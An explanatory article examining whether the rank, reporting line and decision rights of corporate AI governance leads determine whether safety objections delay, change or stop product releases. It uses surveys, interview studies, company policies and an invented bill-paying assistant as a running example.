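# Seniority and reporting lines of AI governance leads: do they affect whether safety concerns stop or change a product release?

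## What is an AI governance lead, and what does it mean for one to prevail?

An AI governance lead is the person who heads the risk, safety, ethics or responsible-AI function at a company that builds or deploys artificial intelligence (AI). The person's title may be head of responsible AI, head of safety, head of preparedness or AI risk officer. The lead's team judges the risks of an AI model or product before customers can use it. Much of the lead's job leads up to the release decision, which is whether to launch, delay, restrict or cancel the model or product. Leads often disagree about this with the executives who want to launch. Companies differ in how senior the lead is and whom the lead reports to, and it is disputed whether either has much effect on who prevails.

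OpenAI advertised one such post in December 2025. According to Business Today (2025), the duties included testing models for dangerous capabilities, working out how those capabilities might cause harm, coordinating safeguards, and interpreting the test results to inform launch decisions.

### Who disagrees, and what each side gains

The governance lead negotiates with the heads of product, engineering and research. The head of product decides what the product does and when it ships, and gains when it sells. The head of engineering usually has to deliver a working system on schedule, and the head of research a more capable model. The most detailed evidence on product teams comes from *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), which is based on interviews, conducted between February and July 2023, with 26 people working on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Interviewees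 described product teams that focused on revenue, reputation and market share, and worked towards goals two weeks to three months away. These teams tended to put a feature due that quarter ahead of a risk that might appear in two years, in a form nobody could yet describe.

The governance side has no comparable number. Ahlawat and colleagues found that even when an ethics team's work changes a product, the harm averted is hard to evaluate, so the team has to keep arguing for its funding. Some teams justified their work by the product side's measures, for instance by choosing fixes that also raised user engagement. Others worried about layoffs. Most of the interviewees were engineers, product managers and researchers, so the study describes governance staff better than governance leads.

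### One release, from design to launch

Alder, an invented company, wants to sell an assistant named Steward that reads a household's bills and pays them from the household's bank account.

- **January.** The head of product proposes Steward, with a launch date of 1 June, and enters it in Alder's register of AI projects. The legal team marks it as high-risk because it moves money. Under Alder's rules, that mark makes a risk review compulsory.
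- **February to April.** Researchers adapt a language model and engineers connect it to the banks. The head of product decides that Steward will pay bills unattended, without asking the customer to confirm, because this is the feature that will sell it.
- **Early May.** Two reviewers on the AI governance lead's staff send Steward 200 forged invoices. It pays nine of them. Their report goes to the lead, the head of product and the head of engineering. The lead objects in writing: Alder should switch off unattended payment until Steward passes a repeat test without paying a single forgery.
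- **Late May.** The three heads meet. The head of product offers to add a warning to the payment screen and keep the date. The chief product officer, who manages the head of product, signs the release decision.

If the lead still disagrees, she can escalate the matter, which means taking it to a higher level, such as the chief executive or the board.

Companies that have review procedures use ones much like this. Ahlawat and colleagues found that the companies with the most established practices put products through several checkpoints and made particular people responsible for approving each stage. Reviewers required essential changes before launch and left changes that would take longer for later versions. Even at companies with a procedure, concerns could still be ignored. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined guidelines recalled being told three months before a major launch,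 "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

It also matters that the review comes late. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Alder decided on unattended payment in the spring. By late May the advertising depends on it, and the lead is asking colleagues to remove something they have already built.

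### Rank, reporting line and decision right

Rank is a person's level in the hierarchy, seen in title, pay and membership of the executive team. OpenAI's preparedness post, for example, came with a salary of $555,000 a year plus equity, as Fortune (2025) reported, which suggests a fairly senior position. The reporting line is the chain of managers above a person, beginning with whoever sets that person's goals, pay and budget. A decision right is what a role may do about a release. The main decision rights, as Alder assigns them, are these:

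| Decision right | What the holder may do | Holder at Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Be informed | See the results of the review | Head of engineering |
| Advise | Recommend for or against launch | AI governance lead |
| Approve | Make the decision and sign it | Chief product officer |
| Block | Stop the release until the holder agrees or a named superior overrules | Security reviewer |
| Appeal | Take the decision to a higher level | AI governance lead |

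Seniority and the power to stop a release do not always go together, although people often speak of a "senior" or "empowered" lead as if they did. Alder's AI governance lead is a vice-president, sits on the executive team and reports to the chief executive. On Steward she can advise and appeal, but the chief product officer can sign off on the launch despite her written objection. The security reviewer is four levels below her and reports to a manager in engineering, but Alder's release software will not publish a product until he ticks a box, and only the head of security can overrule him. If he withholds the tick on 30 May, Steward does not launch on 1 June.

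Such arrangements exist in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that any worker on a Toyota production line may pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. An interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that when a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement".

Organisations also split decision rights between bodies. The drug company AstraZeneca has one board that reviews and approves high-risk uses of AI and a separate service that gives advice, according to *Designing AI Governance Structures* (Spink and Davis, 2025). At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result, according to the company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

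A right to block a release can still be weaker than it looks. The security reviewer's manager works in engineering, wants Steward released on time and writes the reviewer's appraisal. The reviewer may never have withheld approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it.

### Independent functions, embedded functions and the line to the board

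A risk function is independent if its head does not report to the executives whose products it reviews, and embedded if it sits inside the research, engineering or product organisation it reviews. Alder's is independent because the lead reports to the chief executive and the chief product officer has no say over her pay. If Alder moved her team under the head of research, it would become embedded, even if she kept her title and salary. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI made a broadly similar move in July 2026, when it merged safety and research under one vice-president.

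Much of the vocabulary for these arrangements comes from the Three Lines Model, which many large companies use to divide up risk duties. Schuett (2022) adapted it to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. The first line is the research and product teams, who create the risks and must manage them. The second line supports and challenges the first. It includes the risk and compliance staff and is led by a chief risk officer (CRO), the executive responsible for risk across the company. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board. An AI governance lead who reviews releases without running the product does second-line work.

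Independence at this level is limited. The *Three Lines Model* (2020), a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), states that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge are part of how management makes decisions. The institute replaced its guidance in July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*, 2026), but the revision keeps the core structure, according to Mims's *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026). The same limit applies at Alder, where the lead is independent of the chief product officer, but her own manager, the chief executive, may have promised investors that Steward will launch in June.

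A direct line to the board is one answer to that difficulty. The head of internal audit has the fullest form of it. In the 2020 guide, the IIA gives the board the power to hire and fire that person, makes the board the primary reporting line, and provides for private sessions without management. For the chief risk officer, Schuett proposes two lines, one to the chief executive and one to the board's risk committee. With such a line, Alder's lead could tell the directors herself that the chief executive had overruled her about forged invoices. Otherwise, they would learn only what the chief executive chose to pass on. The chief executive's decision would still stand unless the directors chose to step in.

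Independence also requires more than a reporting line. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software on which astronauts' lives depend. Although the three lines are popular, Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether they reduce risk and found none.

### What counts as prevailing

An objection prevails when it delays, changes, restricts or stops the release in the way the objector asked. For Steward, the four outcomes might look like this:

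- **Delay:** Alder moves the launch to August so that engineers can fix the fault and repeat the test.
- **Change:** Steward launches on 1 June, but customers must confirm every payment.
- **Restriction:** Steward pays unattended only for 500 volunteers, and only bills under $50.
- **Cancellation:** Alder abandons the product.

The definition counts a change only if it is made "in the way the objector asked". Alder's lead asked for unattended payment to stay off until Steward passed the test. Compulsory confirmation gives her that, provided it lasts until the repeat test. The trial with volunteers gives her part of it. The warning on the payment screen gives her nothing she asked for, although Alder could truthfully record in the minutes that it "responded to the concern". A two-month delay for unrelated reasons would not count either.

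Many outcomes are partial. In one dispute that Ahlawat and colleagues recount, an ethics team's main request was to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team refused because it saw the functionality as a selling point, but it accepted more cautious settings elsewhere in the system.

### Why it is hard to tell who prevailed

Most of these disputes stay inside the company, and some become public only when someone leaves. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports behind 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and then argued in an October 2026 Atlantic essay that the company's pace of launches left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Counting from departures like this probably overstates the number of defeats, since people who win their arguments have less reason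 to resign. Insiders may not know how often safety concerns prevail either, because many of the staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had little insight into how product teams reached their final decisions.

People drop other objections before anyone writes them down. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff narrowed their requests in advance because they could guess how the product team would respond. This can reverse a comparison between junior and senior leads. Suppose a junior lead has ten concerns in a year, drops seven as hopeless, raises three small ones and wins all three. A senior lead has the same ten concerns, raises them all and wins six. The junior lead's success rate is 100 per cent and the senior lead's is 60 per cent, but the senior lead has changed twice as many releases. A fair count would need to include the concerns that people never raised, which companies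 rarely have any reason to record.

Counting stopped releases has a similar flaw, because frequent stops may come from vigilant reviewers or from careless earlier work that leaves reviewers more to catch. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop became necessary. That count still depends on when someone logged the challenge. An objection logged after the decision shows that a colleague disagreed, but not that the objection could have changed the decision.

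The objector may also have been wrong. If the bank had rejected all nine of Steward's forged payments, a delay to August would have protected nobody and left some households paying late fees that Steward would have prevented. A lead who won every dispute could therefore still make Alder's products worse. Some of the staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed accepted that product managers should make the final call, partly because someone has to weigh a product's benefits and costs as well as its risks. Results are a poor guide to who was right, since a risky launch can turn out well by luck. Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead ask whether the people deciding had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. By that standard, Alder could overrule its lead and still have decided properly.

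## Where do companies place these leads, and what may they decide?

Most companies give AI governance to an existing department. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) analyses a spring 2024 survey by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. Privacy departments had the main responsibility for AI governance at 22 per cent of organisations, legal and compliance departments at another 22 per cent, IT at 17 per cent, data governance at 10, ethics and compliance at 6 and security at 5. Very few organisations had a separate department for responsible AI. The survey probably overstates the share held by privacy departments because a privacy association ran it, and its answers are now more than two years old.

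Which department gets responsibility for AI governance is often partly an accident. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department noticed in 2018 that machine learning might raise legal problems, brought in the IT department, and ended up responsible for AI governance, partly because the programme drifted away from IT after a chief technology officer left. Fuelle and Sentinella suspect that some executives at other companies placed the function in a department they themselves controlled. Such accidents help when comparing companies. If executives place a lead high up because they already care about safety, it is hard to tell whether the lead's position or the executives' attitude made the difference.

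### Rank and reporting line

The IAPP asked to whom the most senior AI governance employee "ultimately reports". The most common answer was the general counsel or head of legal (23 per cent), followed by the chief executive (17 per cent) and the chief information officer (14 per cent), who usually runs a company's internal computer systems. Chief compliance officers accounted for 7 per cent and chief risk officers for 4 per cent. The word "ultimately" makes these figures less informative. Everyone in a company ultimately reports to the chief executive, so most respondents probably named the executive heading their own branch. A vice-president who works directly for the general counsel and a manager three levels further down would have given the same answer.

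Few of these functions are embedded, judging by reporting line. Two per cent of the leads report to a chief product officer and 6 per cent to a chief technology officer. Including those who report to a chief information officer raises the total to 22 per cent. One reason to include them is that at companies that use AI but do not sell it, such as banks and retailers, the chief information officer's staff often build or buy the systems that the lead has to review.

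In this survey, whether a lead reports directly to the chief executive partly reflects company size. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees made up 28 per cent of the sample but 46 per cent of those whose lead reported to the chief executive. In a company of 200 people, the head of almost any function may report to the chief executive, so a direct reporting line is not necessarily a sign of influence.

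In 61 per cent of organisations, the most senior person working on AI governance was a vice-president or higher. In the rest, that person was a director or lower. The table compares rank with what Fuelle and Sentinella treat as two signs of a mature programme: whether respondents felt somewhat or totally confident that their organisation could comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and whether the organisation had an AI governance committee.

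| Most senior AI governance employee | Share of organisations | Confident of complying with the AI Act | Has a governance committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief-level executive | 11% | 52% | 53% |
| Executive vice-president | 13% | 69% | 52% |
| Senior vice-president | 19% | 71% | 59% |
| Vice-president | 18% | 51% | 50% |
| Director | 19% | 53% | 53% |
| Senior manager | 12% | 61% | 29% |
| Manager | 6% | 58% | 36% |

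Confidence does not rise steadily with rank. Organisations led by a senior manager were more confident than those led by a vice-president. Fuelle and Sentinella conclude that a chief-level lead tends to go with a less mature programme, perhaps because companies new to the subject give the job to whoever is already at the top. The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Of the respondents with a chief-level lead, 28 per cent said the AI Act did not apply to them, against 12 per cent of those with a senior vice-president. Among the remaining respondents, 72 per cent of those with a chief-level lead and 81 per cent of those with a senior vice-president were confident, a gap about half the size of the original. Company size also complicates the comparison, since companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were much less likely to have a chief-level lead.

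Confidence about complying with a law does not show that a governance lead can win a disagreement with a head of product. The survey's questions about obstacles are more relevant. Thirty-five per cent of respondents said AI governance had too little representation at senior levels, while only 10 per cent said it lacked support from the board. Forty-four per cent said the function had no clear mandate. Apparently, directors can support AI governance in general and still leave its staff out of the meetings where executives set launch dates.

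Sixty-four per cent of respondents also called their AI governance budget insufficient. In most of the departments that commonly run AI governance, more than 60 per cent had less than $100,000 to spend, which is under a fifth of the salary that OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. A team with that budget may struggle to run the tests it needs to make a convincing objection.

### How many leads can stop a project?

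The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed 500 business leaders at US technology companies online between 30 January and 17 February 2026. All were directors or above at organisations with at least 5,000 employees. Half said that whoever leads AI governance or ethics at their company could stop an important or money-making AI project without anyone else's agreement if it had failed the company's safety and ethical guardrails. Another 42 per cent said that the chief executive or the board would have to intervene or approve the halt. EY gives a margin of error of four percentage points.

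If half of all leads could stop a money-making project alone, blocking rights would be far more common than the complaints in the IAPP survey suggest. The two surveys cover different companies and were conducted two years apart, during a period of rapid growth in AI. EY's figure also warrants caution because the respondents were executives of many kinds describing what a colleague is allowed to do, and some may have been thinking of a written policy that nobody has ever used.

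The authority also applies only when a project fails an established guardrail. If Alder had a written rule that no payment product may pay more than one forged invoice in 200, Steward, its bill-paying assistant, would clearly break it by paying nine, and a lead with this authority could stop the launch. Without such a rule, the lead and the head of product could disagree indefinitely about whether nine in 200 is acceptable. The lead's power to stop a launch therefore depends heavily on who writes the guardrails and how specific they are.

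EY's other results suggest that leads probably don't use this authority often. Eighty-five per cent of the executives said that their organisation puts speed to market first and manages ethical and regulatory risks as the technology develops, while only 15 per cent said that it prioritises exhaustive vetting before launch. The executives also reported that 52 per cent of department-level AI initiatives run without formal approval or oversight, so these projects may never reach a review where a lead could halt them.

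Reporting line probably matters most among the 42 per cent. A lead who needs the chief executive's agreement and reports directly to them can ask for it the same day. One who reports to a director in the privacy department has to persuade that director, and then the general counsel, to pass the request on. Either of them may soften it or decide that it can wait.

### Committees in place of a single lead

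For Fuelle and Sentinella's report, seven companies described how they organize AI governance. Several divide the work between a permanent team and a committee, as the four examples below show.

| Company | Home of the function | Committee or board, and its part |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group (BCG) | Responsible AI team, with a chief AI ethics officer | A council of senior executives gives "review and guidance" on every high-risk use |
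| IBM | Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology, formerly the Chief Privacy Office | An AI Ethics Board governs ethics policies and practices |
| Randstad | Legal and data protection department | A steering committee takes the main decisions on AI use; a separate board advises on ethics |
| Cohere | Responsible Machine Learning team, spread through the company | None described |

BCG gives the most detail about procedure. Before a consulting project starts, staff enter it in a company-wide tool and make an initial estimate of its risks. Once the project goes ahead, specialists in engineering, security, data protection and law carry out a full assessment and record the safeguards that the developers must add. The project's executive sponsor can follow changes in the risks through the tool. High-risk projects, including systems that may involve children, also go to the council. BCG describes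 the council's role as advisory, although an executive sponsor might find it hard to ignore advice from senior colleagues.

A committee changes how much the lead's own rank matters. A mid-ranking lead who presents her findings to a council of senior executives can gain some of their influence if they agree with her. But if the head of product sits on the council and she does not, she may be absent when it decides. Randstad's arrangement partly addresses this problem, because its ethics board can take up a question on its own initiative as well as at the steering committee's request.

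Cohere, which develops AI models for businesses, uses an embedded team instead. Its members include product and compliance staff who build controls into the products, and specialists in safety modelling and security. Cohere presents this arrangement as a strength because concerns pass directly between the team and the people doing the work. Its account does not cover what happens when those people disagree.

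### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives its lead a part in release decisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", reviews major contracts, monitors whether the safety work has enough resources, and rules on how to interpret the policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

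The procedure centres on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's experts assess the dangers of its models and write a draft. Other staff then look for gaps and weak methods. The report and their criticisms go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. The role of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, depends on the kind of decision.

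| Matter | Who decides | Part of the board and the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | Chief executive and RSO | Both learn of the decision promptly afterwards |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks | Chief executive, RSO, board and Trust | Both must approve |
| A change to the policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and RSO | The board consults the Trust |
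| The choice of outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | The board is consulted; the Trust must approve |

At Alder, a procedure like this would replace the chief product officer's signature with those of the chief executive and the AI governance lead. The lead would no longer have to persuade the chief product officer, whose bonus may depend on the launch, but she would still have to deal with the chief executive.

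The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. If both must approve, the RSO can stop a release by refusing, and the policy names no superior who can overrule that refusal. But it does not disclose whom the RSO reports to, or who appoints or can remove the RSO. A chief executive who could replace an unwilling RSO would eventually win most disagreements, although replacing the RSO would be conspicuous and would probably alarm the board.

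Anthropic has given the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to two of its co-founders. In October 2024 it announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would take over from Sam McCandlish, its chief technology officer. Few AI governance leads have probably ranked higher. Neither appointment made the role independent in the sense used here, because both executives help to lead the work whose results the RSO must judge. A founder may find it easy to contradict the chief executive but harder to see faults in a model that his colleagues have spent a year building.

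The bodies above the RSO are also less separate from the founders than they appear in the table. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for its stock market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of share. Together with the employees, the founders can overrule the Trust.

#### Which releases the procedure covers

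The policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. It would not cover an assistant that pays forged invoices, and Anthropic handles lesser harms under other policies. An RSO with great authority over a few extreme dangers may therefore have no formal say in the most common disputes.

Timing also limits the procedure. A Risk Report covers a set of models over a period, so a new model can come out between two reports. If it is significantly more capable than the models already analysed, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of its risks, but the policy's approval steps apply to Risk Reports. For a release between reports, the safeguard is the RSO's general duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions. The RSO also interprets the policy, so a determined RSO could read "relevant" broadly.

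Earlier versions relied more on fixed rules. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, the first version set out the safeguards required at each level of capability, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Someone who objected to a release could point to a missing safeguard. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced most of this with a duty to explain and justify the risks. Anthropic argued that a company that stopped alone might leave AI development to less careful rivals. It still promises to delay in certain cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

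With fewer fixed rules, more depends on who the two signatories are and on their judgement, and they have room to be stricter than the text requires. The policy now states that Anthropic may pause even where none of its commitments applies. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

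#### What other staff may do

Employees below the RSO have two ways to raise concerns. The first is to criticize the draft Risk Report. This criticism goes to the board and the Trust along with the decision, so a researcher's objection can reach the directors in writing even if every manager above her disagrees, but only after the chief executive and the RSO have decided. At least 200 employees must see the final report without redactions, which makes it harder to leave out an awkward result unnoticed.

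The second route is a complaint that the company has broken the policy. Staff may complain anonymously and choose a recipient other than the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The directors receive a quarterly summary of complaints and hear promptly about any that proves justified and involves a serious safety risk. Anthropic (2026) also added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. These channels do not help an employee who thinks a release is dangerous but accepts that the company followed its procedure.

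### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more sharply than Anthropic does. Its Safety Advisory Group can only recommend safeguards to the leadership, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions. Members of the group therefore have to persuade the leadership or rely on the directors, while an adviser at Anthropic who became Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) would gain the authority to sign off.

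How well that last resort works depends partly on whether the directors can judge technical evidence themselves. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and took a seat on the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) describes the committee's job as overseeing risk management at OpenAI and says he hopes to contribute expertise. He also writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. If a lead's objection reached such a director after the leadership had rejected it, it might get a better hearing than it would from a director who knew only the commercial case.

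Staff do see the committee as a place to take a grievance. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, addressed their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They write that all three bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". They also argue that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and unsure what conduct the company allows. If they are right, fewer objections will reach these bodies, whatever powers the bodies have.

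The positions below these bodies have changed during 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI's merger of safety and research in July eliminated the separate post of head of safety. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the same month, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Seven months earlier, the company had been advertising for someone to lead that team's work.

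## How does low rank weaken a warning?

The people who find faults in an AI product usually rank well below the executives who decide whether to release it. The professionals Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could describe at length how they found and measured problems, but they had much less control over whether anyone fixed them. One interviewee, whose team had built a fairness measure into the system their company uses to compare product versions, said, "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another." Measuring a fault takes a product team little work, while fixing it may delay a launch or remove a feature that sells. Ahlawat and colleagues found that a formal release procedure strengthens ethics staff in these negotiations, although an applied scientist at a company with such a procedure still heard that findings would not matter.

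The most direct testimony about rank comes from *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which is based on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations. Eleven of them did their responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of another job. Several interviewees said their own seniority was the reason colleagues listened to their concerns. By contrast, a data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team said, "More senior people are making the decisions." The scientist had seen ethical problems, but communication between the team and the scientist's own managers was difficult. These are people's own explanations of why others did or didn't listen. Senior staff may also have more experience and more friends in the company, which could explain some of the difference.

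Conditions have improved somewhat since then. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 and found that specialist jobs and routine procedures had increasingly replaced the efforts of individual enthusiasts. Yet more than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. The effect of rank is hard to isolate from these studies because interviews were the main method and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Researchers can learn from interviews how a warning failed, but they can seldom tell whether it would have succeeded if a vice-president had given it.

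### Managers soften or stop warnings

A warning from a junior employee normally passes through several managers, and any of them can stop it. As an illustration, suppose that each manager passes on a given warning with probability 0.7, whatever the others do. With one manager between the reviewer and the chief executive, the warning arrives 70 per cent of the time. With four, it arrives 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24, or 24 per cent of the time. More willing managers would make a large difference:

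| Managers in between | Each passes on 70% | Each passes on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 90% |
| Two | 49% | 81% |
| Four | 24% | 66% |

The calculation assumes that the managers decide independently, which they rarely do. If all four have bonuses that depend on a June launch, they will tend to stop the same warnings and let the same ones through, so more than 24 per cent will arrive. A second, separate chain of four managers would also help, raising the chance that at least one copy arrives to 42 per cent.

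Managers can also remove most of a warning's content as they pass it on. At Alder, the reviewers report to the AI governance lead, who reports to the chief executive. Suppose instead that the reviewers worked four levels below the chief executive. A reviewer writes that Steward paid nine of 200 forged invoices. Her manager reports a weakness in fraud detection, the next manager reports that fraud testing is under way, and the one after that reports that Steward is on track for June. Nobody has lied, but the chief executive now has no reason to ask about fraud detection.

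A senior lead has a short route to the chief executive, but she can pass on only the warnings that reach her. If three managers separate her from the people who run the tests, a warning has to get past four people, including her, before the chief executive hears it. Promoting her would not shorten that chain, though it might still help if the managers below her belong to her own function and see passing on bad news as part of their job.

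Some filtering is useful, because junior staff are sometimes wrong and a chief executive cannot read every concern in a large company. But interviews suggest that managers often pass a decision along without judging it, so an objection can go through several managers without any of them thinking it is theirs to decide. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles. Engineers and ethics staff tend to regard product managers as the people who decide, but the product managers saw themselves as upholding standards their superiors had set, and thought hard ethical questions belonged higher up. Some, mostly at larger companies, assumed another team had already dealt with these questions. One said he was "just trusting" that colleagues had approved the tool he was using.

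Senior managers may not notice that warnings aren't reaching them. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them ethics staff at technology companies. One interviewee, included for comparison, was a director from outside the field. He said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and had never seen an ethical problem close to a launch. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

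### Reviewers hear about products late

Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after they had trained a model and were about to deploy it, according to Ali and colleagues. The interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, because their suggestions could still shape the product. Late in the process, teams had to rush to make the same changes before the deadline, if the changes were feasible at all.

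Junior staff have few ways to find out about a product sooner. Those whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed learned about new products largely through acquaintances on product teams, and one manager said that teams sometimes kept their release dates secret. Staff can lose these contacts when a company reorganises. An intern told Ali and colleagues that repeated reorganisations had given his team three different bosses in three months. A senior lead who attends the meetings where executives set launch dates probably doesn't depend on such contacts. But seniority is of limited use to a lead who doesn't attend those meetings and first hears of a product in the last month before launch.

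Late review also changes what reviewers recommend. One interviewee in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had stopped spending much time on recommendations such as collecting new training data, and concentrated on fixes that a team could apply at the end. These fixes can be crude. Before public demonstrations of some forthcoming products, one company blocked a list of terms across all its systems, which broke several of those systems. In a record of accepted recommendations, such fixes would appear as successes for the reviewers, even though the fault in the model remained.

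### Product teams control the data and the budget

A convincing objection needs evidence, and reviewers often have to ask the product team for the means to collect it. Ali and colleagues found that product managers controlled the money for new or relabelled data and the staff time for a fairness evaluation. When the company had set nothing aside for this work, ethics staff sometimes tried to persuade product managers to fund it from their project budgets. Ahlawat and colleagues report that one product team gave its ethics reviewers no way to test the system in the form that customers would use, so the reviewers had to write their own programs to extract its outputs.

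Because cooperation is largely voluntary, the products most in need of a review may get the weakest one. Ethics staff worked most closely with product teams that cared about the subject and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or hostile. Resistance also comes from colleagues with no seniority over the reviewers. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) draws on meetings that researchers joined at a technology organisation, expecting to help improve its templates, checklists and audits. It concluded that the more pressing problem was that practitioners felt little connection to these tools and resisted using them. The study covers a single organisation, but it suggests that a more senior lead would still need the cooperation of the people who build the models.

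Product teams also tend to set the standard of proof. A doctoral student who had interned at a company that earned its money from user engagement told Ali and colleagues that his job was to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost the company more than restraining it. This required forecasting the financial cost of future harm, which he never saw anyone do, and without that proof the company carried on as before.

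A sympathetic executive can make up for some of a team's low rank. Ahlawat and colleagues found that such leaders gave ethics teams staff and money and took their side against product leaders over what to fix before a release. But this support may end when the executive leaves. One interviewee said such teams' work could be "wiped out overnight". A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would defend the team when it got in the way of a launch.

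In a survey by Smith and colleagues, respondents who said their leaders were committed to responsible AI had between 1.9 and 4.4 times the odds of having adopted each of eight practices, such as taking training or testing for bias. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these figures exaggerate how much more common the practices were. If 10 per cent of people without committed leaders tested for bias, odds 4.4 times as high would mean that about 33 per cent of people with committed leaders did. The survey relied on self-reports, only about half of the respondents called themselves product managers, and Google funded the research. None of the eight practices was delaying a release, so the survey provides little evidence about who prevails when a launch date is in dispute.

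Ethics staff can also gain influence without a promotion or a patron. In Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews, product teams gave them much more say during elections, public unrest and scandals in the press, when executives were more worried about bad publicity. At other times, one manager said, a fairness fix that hurt the product and carried no legal risk had "virtually no way" of going ahead.

### Objecting can damage a career

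Technology companies often judge employees by measures such as revenue and user numbers, and an objection that delays a launch can hurt both. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended heavily on shipping products. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed felt this pressure when they raised objections. One had left the company where he started its AI ethics work because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch, with nothing to protect him afterwards. He thought people in this position were "often not senior enough to be making those decisions". Many interviewees thought the risk fell hardest on colleagues from marginalised backgrounds, who were also often the most committed to the work.

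More recent accounts describe the same fear. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. An employee quoted in a campaign post, *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, expected using the official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Such consequences are hard to forbid because they are hard to prove.

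A second illustration shows how this fear can hide disagreement. Suppose a reviewer who objects to Steward loses 3 points through strained relations and a slower promotion, whether or not she succeeds, and gains 10 points if she does. If her chance of success is *p*, objecting is worthwhile only when 10*p* is greater than 3, which means a chance above 30 per cent. Now suppose five reviewers all think Steward is unsafe, but each puts the chance of success at 20 per cent. All five stay silent, and the head of product can truthfully record that nobody objected, even though every reviewer thought the product was unsafe. They might have done better by objecting together, but each would first have had to find out what the others thought.

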